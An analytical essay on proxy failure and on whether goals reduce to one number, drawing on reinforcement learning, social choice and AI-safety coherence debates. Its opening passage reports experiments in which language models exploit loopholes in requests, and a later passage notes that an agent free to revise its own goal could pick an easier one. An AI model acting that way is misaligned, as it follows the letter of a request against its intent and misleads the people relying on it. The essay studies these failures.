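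Choi and colleagues also used 36 stories that Bridgers, Qian and colleagues had written about requests from bosses, equals and subordinates. Llama and Gemini again chose loopholes more often than most of the other models. Who made the request had no consistent effect on the models' choices, although *Loopholes* found that people use loopholes mostly with equals or superiors.

All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Models with greater reasoning ability didn't always exploit loopholes more often, since small models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek R1 generally didn't exploit them. Each test was a single exchange with no reward or punishment, so the experiments can't show whether feedback would make models exploit loopholes more often, or whether giving feedback would first require turning the request into a score, as developers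 often do when they train models on written criteria.

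## The argument for several measures that are never combined

Burns would count rules as proxies, and Ullman and Bridgers would count requests. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, and separately Sacco, don't object to numbers, but they doubt that a regulator has to settle on one. They think several proxies that pull in different directions are safer than a single score, and that living things already work this way.

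### Goals that keep each other in check

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue in their commentary on the article by John and colleagues that proxies do least harm when there are many of them and the mix keeps changing, which they call dynamic diversity. Their main example is the brain. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. Each of these goals is a proxy for evolutionary fitness, but a bad one if an animal pursues nothing else. An animal that only ate would die of thirst, but real animals get thirstier as they eat and stop to drink. They compare the striatum, a region that arbitrates between goals, to a parliament, and describe addiction as a system stuck on one goal.

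John and colleagues instead attribute addiction to a drug's effect on a dopamine signal that different actions share. If all goals compete through that signal, adding more goals won't protect anyone from a drug that acts on the signal itself.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also think diversity depends on periods of separation. They cite research in which too much communication made groups less diverse and less successful, and other research in which groups did better when members worked alone before combining their solutions.

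Another example from Kurth-Nelson and colleagues is a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors against each other, where the winners multiply. If every program plays rock, a newcomer that always plays paper wins every game and takes over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each wave wins every game against the one before, but the population never improves. If the three choices are equally common, no fixed choice wins more often than it loses, so newcomers have to find a new strategy. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues say that researchers have seen the same effect in much more complex games.

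John and colleagues' argument is about diverse proxies, but the programs in this example multiply according to a single measure, their success against the rest of the population. The example shows that a single measure does less damage when the agents differ from each other, which John and colleagues could accept without changing their definition.

### Sacco on bodies and utility

In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, Sacco (2024) criticises the economist's assumption that people maximise utility. He traces it to a tradition from Jeremy Bentham to William Stanley Jevons, and thinks those who hold it mistake pleasure for what an organism needs, which is survival and health. His example is the "super-addictive" product, which manufacturers design to raise dopamine. An economist who infers utility from purchases may conclude that the market is giving people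 what they want, while someone who starts from health would call the same sales a proxy failure.

Sacco proposes starting from allostasis instead. In allostasis, the brain predicts what the body will need and moves the body's targets in advance, as when the heart speeds up before a race, instead of correcting each deviation from a constant state after it occurs. The needs for food, water, rest and temperature control compete within the same body, and people also want things like autonomy and meaning. Sacco concludes that the brain balances many constraints rather than optimising a single measure of utility.

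Two of Sacco's own descriptions fit badly with that conclusion. He writes that dopamine evolved to give a "scalar approximation" of the net benefits an animal can expect. He also defines allostasis as adjusting targets to minimise the long-term costs of trade-offs between competing demands, and a total cost is one number. The biology he describes does count strongly against the separate claim that more of something is always better. John and colleagues welcome his proposal but note that it gives little detail on how to prevent the harm from super-addictive products.

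### Giving up consistency

In their reply, John and colleagues maintain that any set of inputs can be redescribed as one number if it leads to consistent decisions. But they accept that Kurth-Nelson and colleagues and Sacco avoid this conclusion by rejecting the premise that decisions are consistent. Proxies that conflict with each other need not produce consistent decisions, and John and colleagues cite work by Arrow and by Kapeller and colleagues on rankings that cannot be reconciled.

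They then describe two ways a regulator might use this. One is to change the proxy from time to time, leaving each in place long enough for agents to produce more of it but not long enough to learn to exploit it. Suppose a rat farm in Hanoi needed three months to produce its first tails. If the city had paid for tails for two months, then for sealed burrows and then for clean sewers, nobody would have had a reason to start a farm. But rotation would not have stopped people from cutting the tails off live rats, which takes no preparation. And if people had expected the city to pay for tails again the following spring, some would have kept a farm going until then.

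The other possibility is to give different teams different proxies and keep the teams partly isolated, so that the proxies don't merge into what John and colleagues call a "meta-proxy". One team might hunt rats while another repairs sewers. The city would still have to divide its budget between them. If it did so consistently, by comparing what each team had achieved, the city itself would be judging both teams on a single scale. John and colleagues suspect that no arrangement will be best everywhere.

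### A learner with four needs

As evidence that proxies can work without being consistent, John and colleagues cite research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The paper they cite, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the advantages of separate modules may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". The same group reported a simpler version of the experiment a year earlier.

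In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues placed a simulated agent on a grid with four resources, one centred near each corner. The agent had four internal levels, comparable to water or sugar in the blood. Each level began at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 with every step. Standing on one resource restored one level while the other three fell, so the agent had to keep moving. It could see only the nine squares around it and its own levels.

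This setting comes from homeostatic reinforcement learning. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* explains that this approach combines the physiological idea of keeping the body's state nearly constant with the mathematics of learning from reward.

Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of learner, each with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The first had one neural network and one reward, which depended on how far all four needs were from their targets. The second had four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded for a single need. Every module assigned a value to each possible move. The agent added these values across modules and usually chose the move with the highest total.

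The modular agent reached a steady state sooner, while the combined agent overshot its targets at first. The combined agent also did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start, whereas the modular agent needed almost no random moves to match or beat the best combined agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modules explore for one another, because a trip to find water also takes the food module somewhere new. They had tuned the settings for the combined agent and reused them for the modular one, so the choice of settings did not favour the modular agent.

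Halfway through, at step 15,000, they fixed one need at 20, a level neither learner had seen before. Across 50 runs of each kind, the modular agents kept the other three needs steady, and the combined agents showed no clear recovery. This is the result closest to John and colleagues' remark about changing environments, but the reward formula may explain part of it. If *d* is the distance of a need from its target, the combined agent's reward was the reduction in

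√(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴),

and each module's reward was the reduction in √(*d*⁴), which is just *d*².

Suppose one need is 1 away from its target and the others are exactly on target. Correcting it earns a reward of 1 in either system. If the fourth need is then held at 20, which is 15 away from its target, the module still earns 1 for the same correction. But since 15⁴ is 50,625, the combined measure falls only from about 225.002 to 225, and the correction earns about 0.002. Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed need no longer contributes any reward. But if it stayed in the formula, it also removed nearly all the reward for looking after the other needs. The sum of the squares of the four distances is also a single number, and using it would have avoided this problem, since the correction would earn 1 whether or not the fourth need was held at 20.

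The modular agent also combines its measures eventually. It adds up the modules' values to rank the available moves on one scale, as John and colleagues say a consistent chooser must. The experiment therefore compares combining measures early, in the reward, with combining them late, just before the agent acts.

Combining measures only when choosing an action can lead to different choices than combining them earlier, and sometimes to worse ones. Standard methods train a separate module for each measure, as if that module will also choose the next move. Suppose an agent can eat nearby food worth 6, or walk to a fork where it can have either food worth 8 or water worth 8, but not both. Because the fork is one step away, the agent counts those rewards at half their value. The food and water modules each value the fork at 4, because each is trained as if it will choose there. Their total of 8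 exceeds 6, so the agent walks to the fork, where it can get only one reward, worth 4 after the discount.

| Option | Food module | Water module | Total | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat nearby | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Walk to the fork | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Each module estimates value as if it will control the choice at the fork, so the sum of the estimates counts two rewards when the agent will receive only one. A learner trained on a single combined reward would choose the nearby food.

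The experiment also provides little evidence about proxy failure. The levels that determined the reward were the same levels the agents were supposed to keep steady, so the proxy and the goal could not diverge in the usual way. The experiment supports the claim that separate modules help agents learn faster and adapt better in a toy world with four equally important needs and resources that never ran out.

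### "Reward is enough" and the reply

A larger dispute about single rewards began in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published *Reward is enough*. They proposed that intelligence, in animals and machines, can be understood as a means of maximising reward. By reward they meant a single number, which they said could represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as attitudes to risk. They regarded learning with several objectives as a solution to special cases, and preferred the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward.

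Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that Silver and colleagues have this the wrong way round. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards. They also argue that weighted sums cannot find every good compromise. Silver and colleagues had mentioned a kitchen robot that might serve its user's health or the user's approval. Suppose it can cook three meals:

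| Meal | Health | Enjoyment | Equal weights | 80% health | Lower of the two marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Cake | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Soup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No meal Pareto-dominates the soup, but the soup never has the highest weighted sum, because with any weights either the salad or the cake scores at least 5. A robot that maximises a weighted sum will therefore never serve the soup, even to a user who wants some of both at every meal.

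Soup scores highest in the last column, which is also a single number, so the example rules out weighted sums but not scalars in general. It also shows how easily a designer can choose the wrong scalar. If the robot takes the lower mark for each meal and adds these up over a week, soup every day earns 28 and alternating salad and cake earns nothing. If it instead totals each measure over the week and then takes the lower total, soup still earns 28, but four salads and three cakes earn 30. Vamplew and colleagues have this sort of difficulty in mind when they say it is usually easier to specify several rewards than to find one formula that captures everything.

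They add that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as lexicographic ones. That is true when the measures vary continuously, but not when they are yes/no cues like those in the heart-attack tree.

Their argument about changing priorities is stronger. If the user's doctor makes health the priority, a robot that has kept both marks can switch to salad immediately, but one that has learned only the equal-weight scores of 5, 5 and 4 can't work out what to cook, because those scores no longer contain the separate marks.

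Separate estimates can also show when a choice is unfamiliar. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. A system that tracks animal safety, human safety and production separately could detect that it has never had to trade these off against each other, and then shut down or call a person. Afterwards, it could report which trade-off it had made, whereas a system with a single total could report only that the chosen action had scored highest.

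Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology, noting that an animal has separate signals for the taste of salt, for having swallowed it and for its concentration in the blood. They accept that part of the prefrontal cortex may compare different goods on a single scale, but object that the goods' relative values depend on the animal's state, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. A formula can take hunger into account, however. In the grid experiment, the combined reward depended on current levels, so the reward for eating shrank as the agent approached its target. The value of food can therefore change with the animal's state while each action in each state still has a single number.

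Vamplew and colleagues end up closer to Silver and colleagues' view than the two titles suggest. Their system learns a set of good policies for different priorities, then uses a utility function to select one. A person can review the result and change the utility function. The measures stay separate while the system learns, but it compares the policies on one scale when it has to act.

### One number is not the same as no limit

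Silver and colleagues illustrated their hypothesis with an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. As remedies, they cite proposals to consider safety and ethics as separate objectives and to satisfice, which means accepting a result that is good enough.

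The second remedy needs only one number. The danger comes from a reward that keeps rising with every pebble. If the agent got no reward for pebbles after the hundredth, its reward would still be a scalar, but the agent would have no reason to build a company.

Another example is a heating system whose target is 20 degrees and whose score is minus the squared distance from that target. It scores −25 at 15 degrees, 0 at 20, −25 at 25 and −400 at 40. The score is a scalar that ranks every temperature, and a higher score is always better, up to the maximum of zero. More heat raises the score only when the temperature is below 20 degrees.

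| | No upper limit | A target |
|---|---|---|
| **One number** | A cent for every rat tail | Squared distance from 20 degrees |
| **Several numbers, kept apart** | Any change that improves one café mark without lowering the other | A separate target for each of the four needs |

Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how much the limit can matter. The robot started with 3 units of each and gave up all the beauty for a little more happiness. If its score were instead minus the squared difference between happiness and a target of 3.5, it could reach the target with spare resources and stop there. Beauty would stay at 3, and true value would rise from 6 to 6.5. Keeping several proxies separate would not have protected beauty if none of them measured it.

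The target has to be reasonable, though. With a target of 4.2, the robot would have to give up so much beauty that true value would fall to 4.9 at best. Someone has to know roughly how much is enough, and for proxies such as test scores or citations, that may be no easier to know than the goal itself.

Setting a target doesn't stop people from faking the measurement either. In control theory, a controller acts on a target system and uses a signal to track its state. In an office, the thermostat is the controller, the office is the target system and the temperature reading is the signal. If the thermometer is faulty, the office may be too hot through nobody's fault, which is open failure. If a worker who likes warmth puts an ice pack on the thermostat, the office can reach 25 degrees while the reading stays at the desired 20, which is closed failure. John and colleagues quote another commentator,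 Pernu, for the distinction. A signal failure alone doesn't count as proxy failure, in which the target system "hacks the proxy". The worker has no reason to push the reading past 20, just as students had no reason to push their scores past 50, but that doesn't limit how hot the room gets.

### Language models with targets

Some recent proposals apply set points to language models. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) draws on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's work on stable systems to recommend two control loops for agents built on these models. The inner loop corrects the agent when it drifts from its task. If the corrections keep failing, the outer loop revises how the agent represents the goal. This is similar to Sacco's allostasis, in which the targets move. The proposal treats the outer loop as an open engineering problem. One clear risk is that an agent allowed to revise its own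 goal could choose an easier one, which would also make the corrections succeed.

Language models can have trouble with even one numerical target. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measured whether agents keep working until they have produced a required number of valid results. Many set-ups succeeded when the target was 10 but failed by 50 or 100. With a standard agent framework, GPT-4.1 mini reached its target in about 8% of tasks. About 92% of its submissions were duplicates, and it usually ran out of budget. Adding a general-purpose memory halved the duplicates, but the agent then stopped too early in 58% of tasks and succeeded in only 6%. The researchers' own controller, designed to enforce the target, eliminated duplicates and raised success to 72%.

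GPT-4.1, a larger model, did better with the same general-purpose memory, reaching its target in 47% of tasks with almost no duplicates. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may persist for longer. The failures resemble those of a poor proxy in one respect, since an agent's count of its submissions would have kept rising while it handed in the same results. But the agents only had to reach a required count. Keeping a room at 20 degrees, or four needs near 5, also means noticing an excess and reversing it, which this test did not require.

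## Does consistent choice require a single number?

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues avoid the single number by giving up consistent decisions, but a regulator may not have to give up that much. John and colleagues write that a regulator that ranks its options can describe them with a scalar. For a finite list, this can be proved by counting how many options rank below each one. Converting a ranking to a number can still fail when options vary continuously, when the regulator leaves some pairs unranked, or when it has to assign rewards one step at a time.

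### A priority order that no score can match

Suppose a city choosing a water supply always prefers purer water, however small the difference, and considers price only when supplies are equally pure. If purity can take any real value, the city's preferences are complete and transitive, yet no function can consistently assign higher numbers to the supplies it prefers. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) traces this result back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954.

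The proof in Mark Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, needs only two prices, cheap and dear. Assume that a matching score exists.

1. At each level of purity, the cheap supply ranks above the dear one, so there is a gap between their two scores.
2. At any higher purity, even the dear supply ranks above the cheap one from the lower level. The gaps for different levels therefore never overlap.
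3. Every gap contains a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one from each gap, and every level of purity has a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that nobody can do this for the real numbers. There are too few fractions to go round, so the score cannot exist.

This condition is easy to forget. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* criticises the finance scholars Fama and Miller for assuming that a complete and transitive ranking is enough, and John and colleagues' wording leaves the same gap. Dean proves that if the ranking is also continuous, a single number can represent it when the options are described by lists of real numbers. A ranking is continuous if, whenever *x* is better than *y*, everything close enough to *x* is better than everything close enough to *y*. The city's ranking isn't continuous, because a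 cheap supply ranks above an equally pure expensive one but falls below it if the cheap supply becomes even slightly less pure.

In practice, a laboratory reports purity to a fixed number of digits. Shi and colleagues prove that a strict priority order has a utility function exactly when every attribute except the least important has countably many levels (few enough to number 1, 2, 3 and so on). If the city rounds purity to a whole number and measures cheapness by some *c* ≥ 0, the score

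purity + *c*/(1 + *c*)

works, because the second term never reaches 1. A supply with purity 7 and cheapness 3 scores 7.75, still below the 8 of the dearest supply with purity 8. Rounding does alter the ranking slightly, since price now decides between supplies whose purity differs by less than the instrument shows. Debreu's example refutes the general claim, but it hardly affects proxies like rat tails, test scores and citations, which people record as whole numbers or to a few decimal places.

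### Products that beat each other in a circle

Conflicting criteria are a more practical problem. Suppose a shopper ranks three vacuum cleaners on price, noise and suction:

| | Price | Noise | Suction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Beta | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Gamma | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Alpha beats Beta on price and suction, Beta beats Gamma on price and noise, and Gamma beats Alpha on noise and suction. A shopper who prefers whichever product wins on more criteria has cyclic preferences, which no single score can represent. The shopper can still choose by comparing two products and then comparing the winner with the third. But the product considered last always wins, so each manufacturer would like the shopper to look at its model last.

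Giving 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place removes the cycle, because every product then ties at 3 points. But if Gamma goes off sale, Alpha beats Beta on two of the three criteria. Whether Alpha and Beta tie therefore depends on whether Gamma is on sale, even though the shopper may not want it.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer method escapes this kind of trouble. With three or more options and a finite number of rankings to combine, no method can always produce a complete and transitive overall ranking and also meet these three conditions:

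- If every criterion puts *x* above *y*, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of *x* and *y* depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion settles every comparison whatever the others show.

The points method breaks the second condition, and buying on price alone breaks the third. *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II* (2010) notes that Arrow's theorem covers any way of combining any rankings, not just votes. Dropping transitivity doesn't help much. According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), the methods this allows usually involve a weaker kind of dictatorship or break another condition that theorists consider indispensable.

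Kapeller, Schütz and Steinerberger (2013), in *The impossibility of rational consumer choice*, apply this reasoning to a single consumer, replacing the voters with the aspects of a product. They argue that the usual account of rational choice can produce a similar paradox when those aspects have no common measure. Their proposed solution follows Herbert Simon and Amos Tversky, who both studied how people choose by simple rules. Burns wanted to count such heuristics as proxies.

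Markey-Towler (2013), in a clarifying note also titled *The Impossibility of Rational Consumer Choice*, agrees that perfectly rational choice is impossible in reality, but denies that the consumer's problem has the same mathematical structure as Arrow's. At least one difference is that Arrow's conditions let the method use only the order of the options on each criterion, whereas a consumer may also know how far apart they are. A shopper who knows that Beta costs 20 euros more than Alpha and is 5 decibels quieter can decide how many euros a decibel is worth and add up the results. This gives each option a single number, and so a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem therefore supports John and colleagues' critics only where nobody can say how much of one criterion is worth how much of another.

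### Leaving some pairs unranked

A regulator can also decline to rank some pairs. Someone who prefers one café to another only when it Pareto-dominates the other has consistent preferences, with no cycles, but doesn't rank the Anchor (8 for food, 3 for quiet) against the Bell (6 for food, 7 for quiet).

One number cannot represent such preferences, but a set of utility functions can. Option *x* is at least as good as *y* if every function in the set gives *x* at least as high a value. For the cafés, the functions are the food mark and the quiet mark. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes the set as a committee that switches options only if no member vetoes the change. He argues that any preferences without cycles over finitely many options correspond to some committee of this kind. The number of members in the smallest such committee is the "order dimension"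 of the preferences, which is two for the cafés.

Unranked options can't always be given the same score. Suppose the Anchor adds a free dessert, which raises its food mark to 9. The Anchor with dessert is better than the Anchor without, yet neither ranks above or below the Bell. If both had the Bell's score, they would have the same score as each other, even though one is better. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley calls the missing comparison a preferential gap. Unlike a tie, a preferential gap may remain after a small improvement to one option.

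The standard argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Suppose a person holds a voucher for the Anchor with dessert. They swap it for a Bell voucher, then swap that for an Anchor voucher without dessert. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they have lost a dessert. This can happen even if they knew about both offers from the start. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson used it in a 2022 book to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

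Thornley replies that the person's preferences permit the two swaps but don't require them. The person can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After swapping the Anchor with dessert for the Bell, they would refuse to swap the Bell for the Anchor without dessert. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never forces the person to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they know what offers are coming and can plan ahead.

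Thornley was attacking the common AI safety argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because theorems show that anything else wastes resources. Some critics replied that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One objected that an agent with no preference between two goods should let a trader swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, but Thornley's policy gives the agent a reason to refuse. Wentworth later offered *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), for a world without chance where only the final state matters.

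By then Wentworth had also changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John and David share a pizza and each can veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best of the three and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose that over 100 evenings they would get 50 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 20 pepperoni pizzas. If John lets 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and David lets 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, they get 40, 30 and 30 instead, which is better for both. Wentworth concludes that such a committee has a reason to sign a contract allowing these trades, with some randomness to keep the amount of anchovy constant. He argues that the contract fills in the missing preferences, so that the committee behaves like a single utility maximiser.

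Wentworth presents this as a sketch and lists its weak points. For example, John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument also assumes that the committee accepts only swaps it positively prefers. Thornley's less strict policy allows an agent to swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, but once the agent has given up pepperoni, it can't return to mushroom. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore move towards what it prefers without a contract that fills those gaps.

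The drawback is that choices depend on history. Someone who starts with a Bell voucher may swap it for the Anchor without dessert, but someone who gave up the dessert to get the Bell must refuse that swap. If people make all the swaps the policy allows, no number attached to the vouchers alone can reproduce their choices. A number attached to each voucher and its history might, but John and colleagues define a proxy as an output or property of the agent, and the regulator's past offers are neither.

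### Scores that are not weighted sums

Even when one number is available, it may not be the sum that regulators usually calculate. The kitchen robot's soup could not get the highest weighted sum under any weights, but it did have the highest lower mark. It also comes first if we add the square roots of the marks. Dividing the earlier marks by ten makes salad (1, 0), cake (0, 1) and soup (0.4, 0.4), so the soup gets about 1.26 and the other meals get 1 each. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the meals on either mark, so whether the compromise can get the highest sum depends on how the marks are scaled.

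### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. Besides completeness and transitivity, they take two conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

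- **Independence:** if *A* is at least as good as *B*, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of *C*.
- **Continuity:** if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* at least as good as *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. (This isn't the continuity that Debreu's example violates.)

Given all four conditions, every history has a utility, and gambles rank by their average utility. The reward for a step could then be the utility after it minus the utility before it, but that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. Putting the same step *t* in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor *γ*(*t*) between 0 and 1. Utility then has the form

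*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where *r* is the reward.

A taste for variety breaks the fifth condition. Suppose a diner wants salad at one meal and cake at the other, in either order. Cake is the better dinner after a salad lunch, and salad is the better dinner after a cake lunch, but under the fifth condition lunch can only scale the difference in value between the two dinners, not reverse it. Adding up rewards leads to the same conflict. Together, the two varied days contain the same lunches and dinners as the two repetitive days, so both pairs have the same total reward, and the varied days can't both beat both repetitive days. Abel and colleagues had shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express some tasks, and that efficient algorithms can identify which ones. The diner's problem disappears if the agent can observe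 at dinner what it had for lunch, because cake after salad and cake after cake are then different steps and can have different rewards.

Goals with a constraint can break independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest average earnings it can get while keeping its average safety score at zero or above:

| Plan | Earnings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 1.5 |
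| Half B, half C | 5 | 1 |

The firm prefers A to B, because B violates the constraint. But it prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C, because both mixtures are safe enough and the first earns more. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals don't always fit their conditions. That could count against the goal or against the condition it violates, but limits on an average, such as a cap on a fleet's emissions, are so common that it would be hard to defend calling them all irrational. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the drawback of accepting the hypothesis is that a reward function can't encode goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable.

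In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) require a reward to rank all policies (rules for how to act) correctly, not just put the best one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They prove that if any Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several separate rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. So, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward can express strict priorities among the rewards, constraints on them, or the goal of maximising whichever reward has the lowest total.

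If we rank the kitchen robot's policies by the lower of their two average marks, always serving salad and always serving cake both get 0, while tossing a coin between them each evening gets 0.5. But no reward per meal can reproduce this ranking, because the coin-toss policy's average reward is always exactly halfway between those of the other two and so can't exceed both.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring each outcome by its square root reproduces this preference, giving about 2.24 for the certain 5 and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. But rewards arrive in steps and add up. Gaining 5 raises the square root by 2.24 for an agent that has nothing, but by only 1 for an agent that already has 4, so the same step would need two different rewards. Skalse and Abate prove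 that, for the discount factors researchers normally use, no Markov reward can reproduce a curve like the square root over every possible sequence of steps. They acknowledge an exception when only one route leads to each state, because the state then records the agent's past.

Their last class consists of instructions about what remains possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one building, a designer could list the rooms from which a robot can't get back and penalise entering them. The same penalties would be wrong in another building where different doors lock. For each environment, there is an ordinary reward that expresses the instruction, but no single reward does so in all of them.

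These results show the limits of rewards that ignore the past and the surroundings. They don't refute John and colleagues' broader claim, because a number calculated from the whole history can reward variety or caution.

### Whether the number does any work

A number explains less when the analyst has more freedom to choose it. Skalse and Abate remark that if a task is one fixed policy without randomness, some reward always makes that policy optimal, such as a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The same method could describe even a stone as maximising a reward for staying where it is.

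An inferred number is more informative if it predicts choices that nobody used to construct it. Suppose a researcher knows only three of the grant committee's verdicts: Ada beats Ben, Ben ties with Cho, and Cho beats Dev. Any scores that fit these verdicts also predict the other three, and the committee could have contradicted those predictions by preferring Dev to Ada. Correct predictions are evidence that the committee is consistent, but they don't show that it uses scores.

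Two committees can rank the same applicants identically even if one adds up points and the other decides by discussion. Changing a total would affect only the first committee's choice. If a clerk mistakenly adds ten points to Dev's total, that committee gives him the grant. The second committee keeps no totals, so to get the grant Dev would have to change what its members think of him.

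## Does feedback need a number to push a proxy away from its goal?

John and colleagues claim that feedback in general depends on a single-number proxy, both when a regulator selects agents by rank and when it hands out rewards. Computer scientists have built selection processes that never calculate a total score, and others that give part of their feedback in words. These can help test how much proxy failure depends on a number.

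### Requiring a win on every measure

A regulator can avoid totals by preferring one option to another only when it Pareto-dominates it. How often this settles a comparison depends on the number of measures. Suppose two random options have *k* independent measures and never tie. The first option wins on all *k* with probability 2^(−*k*), and so does the second, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−*k*). Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, derive this formula. The last column below extends the calculation to a group of 100 random options:

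| Measures | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Dominated options among 100, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99 |
| 2 | 50% | 95 |
| 5 | 6% | 56 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6 |

A regulator that discards every dominated option keeps only the best of the 100 when it uses one measure, but about 94 when it uses ten, so most poor options survive along with the good ones. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial problems where each option combined ten yes/no choices. Fewer than 5% of the options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) points out that with very many objectives, some selection methods effectively choose at random from the undominated options.

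Selection weakens less if the measures tend to rise and fall together. With two normally distributed measures whose correlation is 0.5, one option is better on both measures in two thirds of pairs, compared with half when the measures are uncorrelated.

Engineers can also restore selection pressure by going back to single numbers, which supports John and colleagues. According to *A Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm with Angle-Based Selection and Shift-Based Density Estimation* (2017), two families of methods avoid the loss of pressure because they don't rely on dominance. One splits the task into many single-number problems with different weights, and the other scores whole sets of options on one indicator.

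But weak selection doesn't protect a regulator from cheating. The formula describes options that differ at random on every measure, whereas a cheat can raise one measure without changing the rest. If a café owner buys good reviews of the food and changes nothing else, the result dominates the honest option. Nothing can dominate an option that comes first on any single measure, however bad it is on the others. If Hanoi had judged rat-catchers by tails, sealed burrows and clean sewers, and had dropped only the dominated ones, the biggest rat farm would have stayed in the programme. Honest rat-catchers who came first on burrows or sewers would have stayed too.

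### Selecting by one test at a time

Evolutionary computing improves computer programs by copying the more successful ones with random changes, over many generations. The programmer usually has a set of test cases with known answers. A common method, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and copies the one with the best total or average result. Lexicase selection never adds the results up. Dolson (2023), in *Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, describes how it chooses each parent:

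1. Pick a test at random and eliminate every program that does worse on it than the best one.
2. Pick another test at random and do the same with the programs that are left.
3. Stop when one program remains. If the tests run out first, choose at random among the survivors.

The next parent is chosen using a new random order. When results are decimals, exact ties are rare, so a variant called ε-lexicase also keeps programs within a margin ε of the best.

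Suppose half of a large population consists of Ash programs, which pass tests 1 and 2 but fail test 3, and the other half of Birch programs, which pass only test 3. Under lexicase selection, the first test settles the matter. Ash therefore supplies two thirds of the parents and Birch one third, however many copies of each there are. If a tournament compares the totals of two random programs instead, a Birch program becomes a parent only when it meets another Birch. Without random changes, the share of Ash develops like this:

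| Generation | Tournament on totals | Lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 94% | 67% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 67% |

In this example, selecting on the total does amplify more than lexicase selection. Ash takes over under tournament selection, but its share stops at two thirds under lexicase selection, because extra copies only compete with each other for the same tests. If Ash owed its results to a trick that worked on tests 1 and 2, the trick would also stop spreading at two thirds of the population under lexicase selection.

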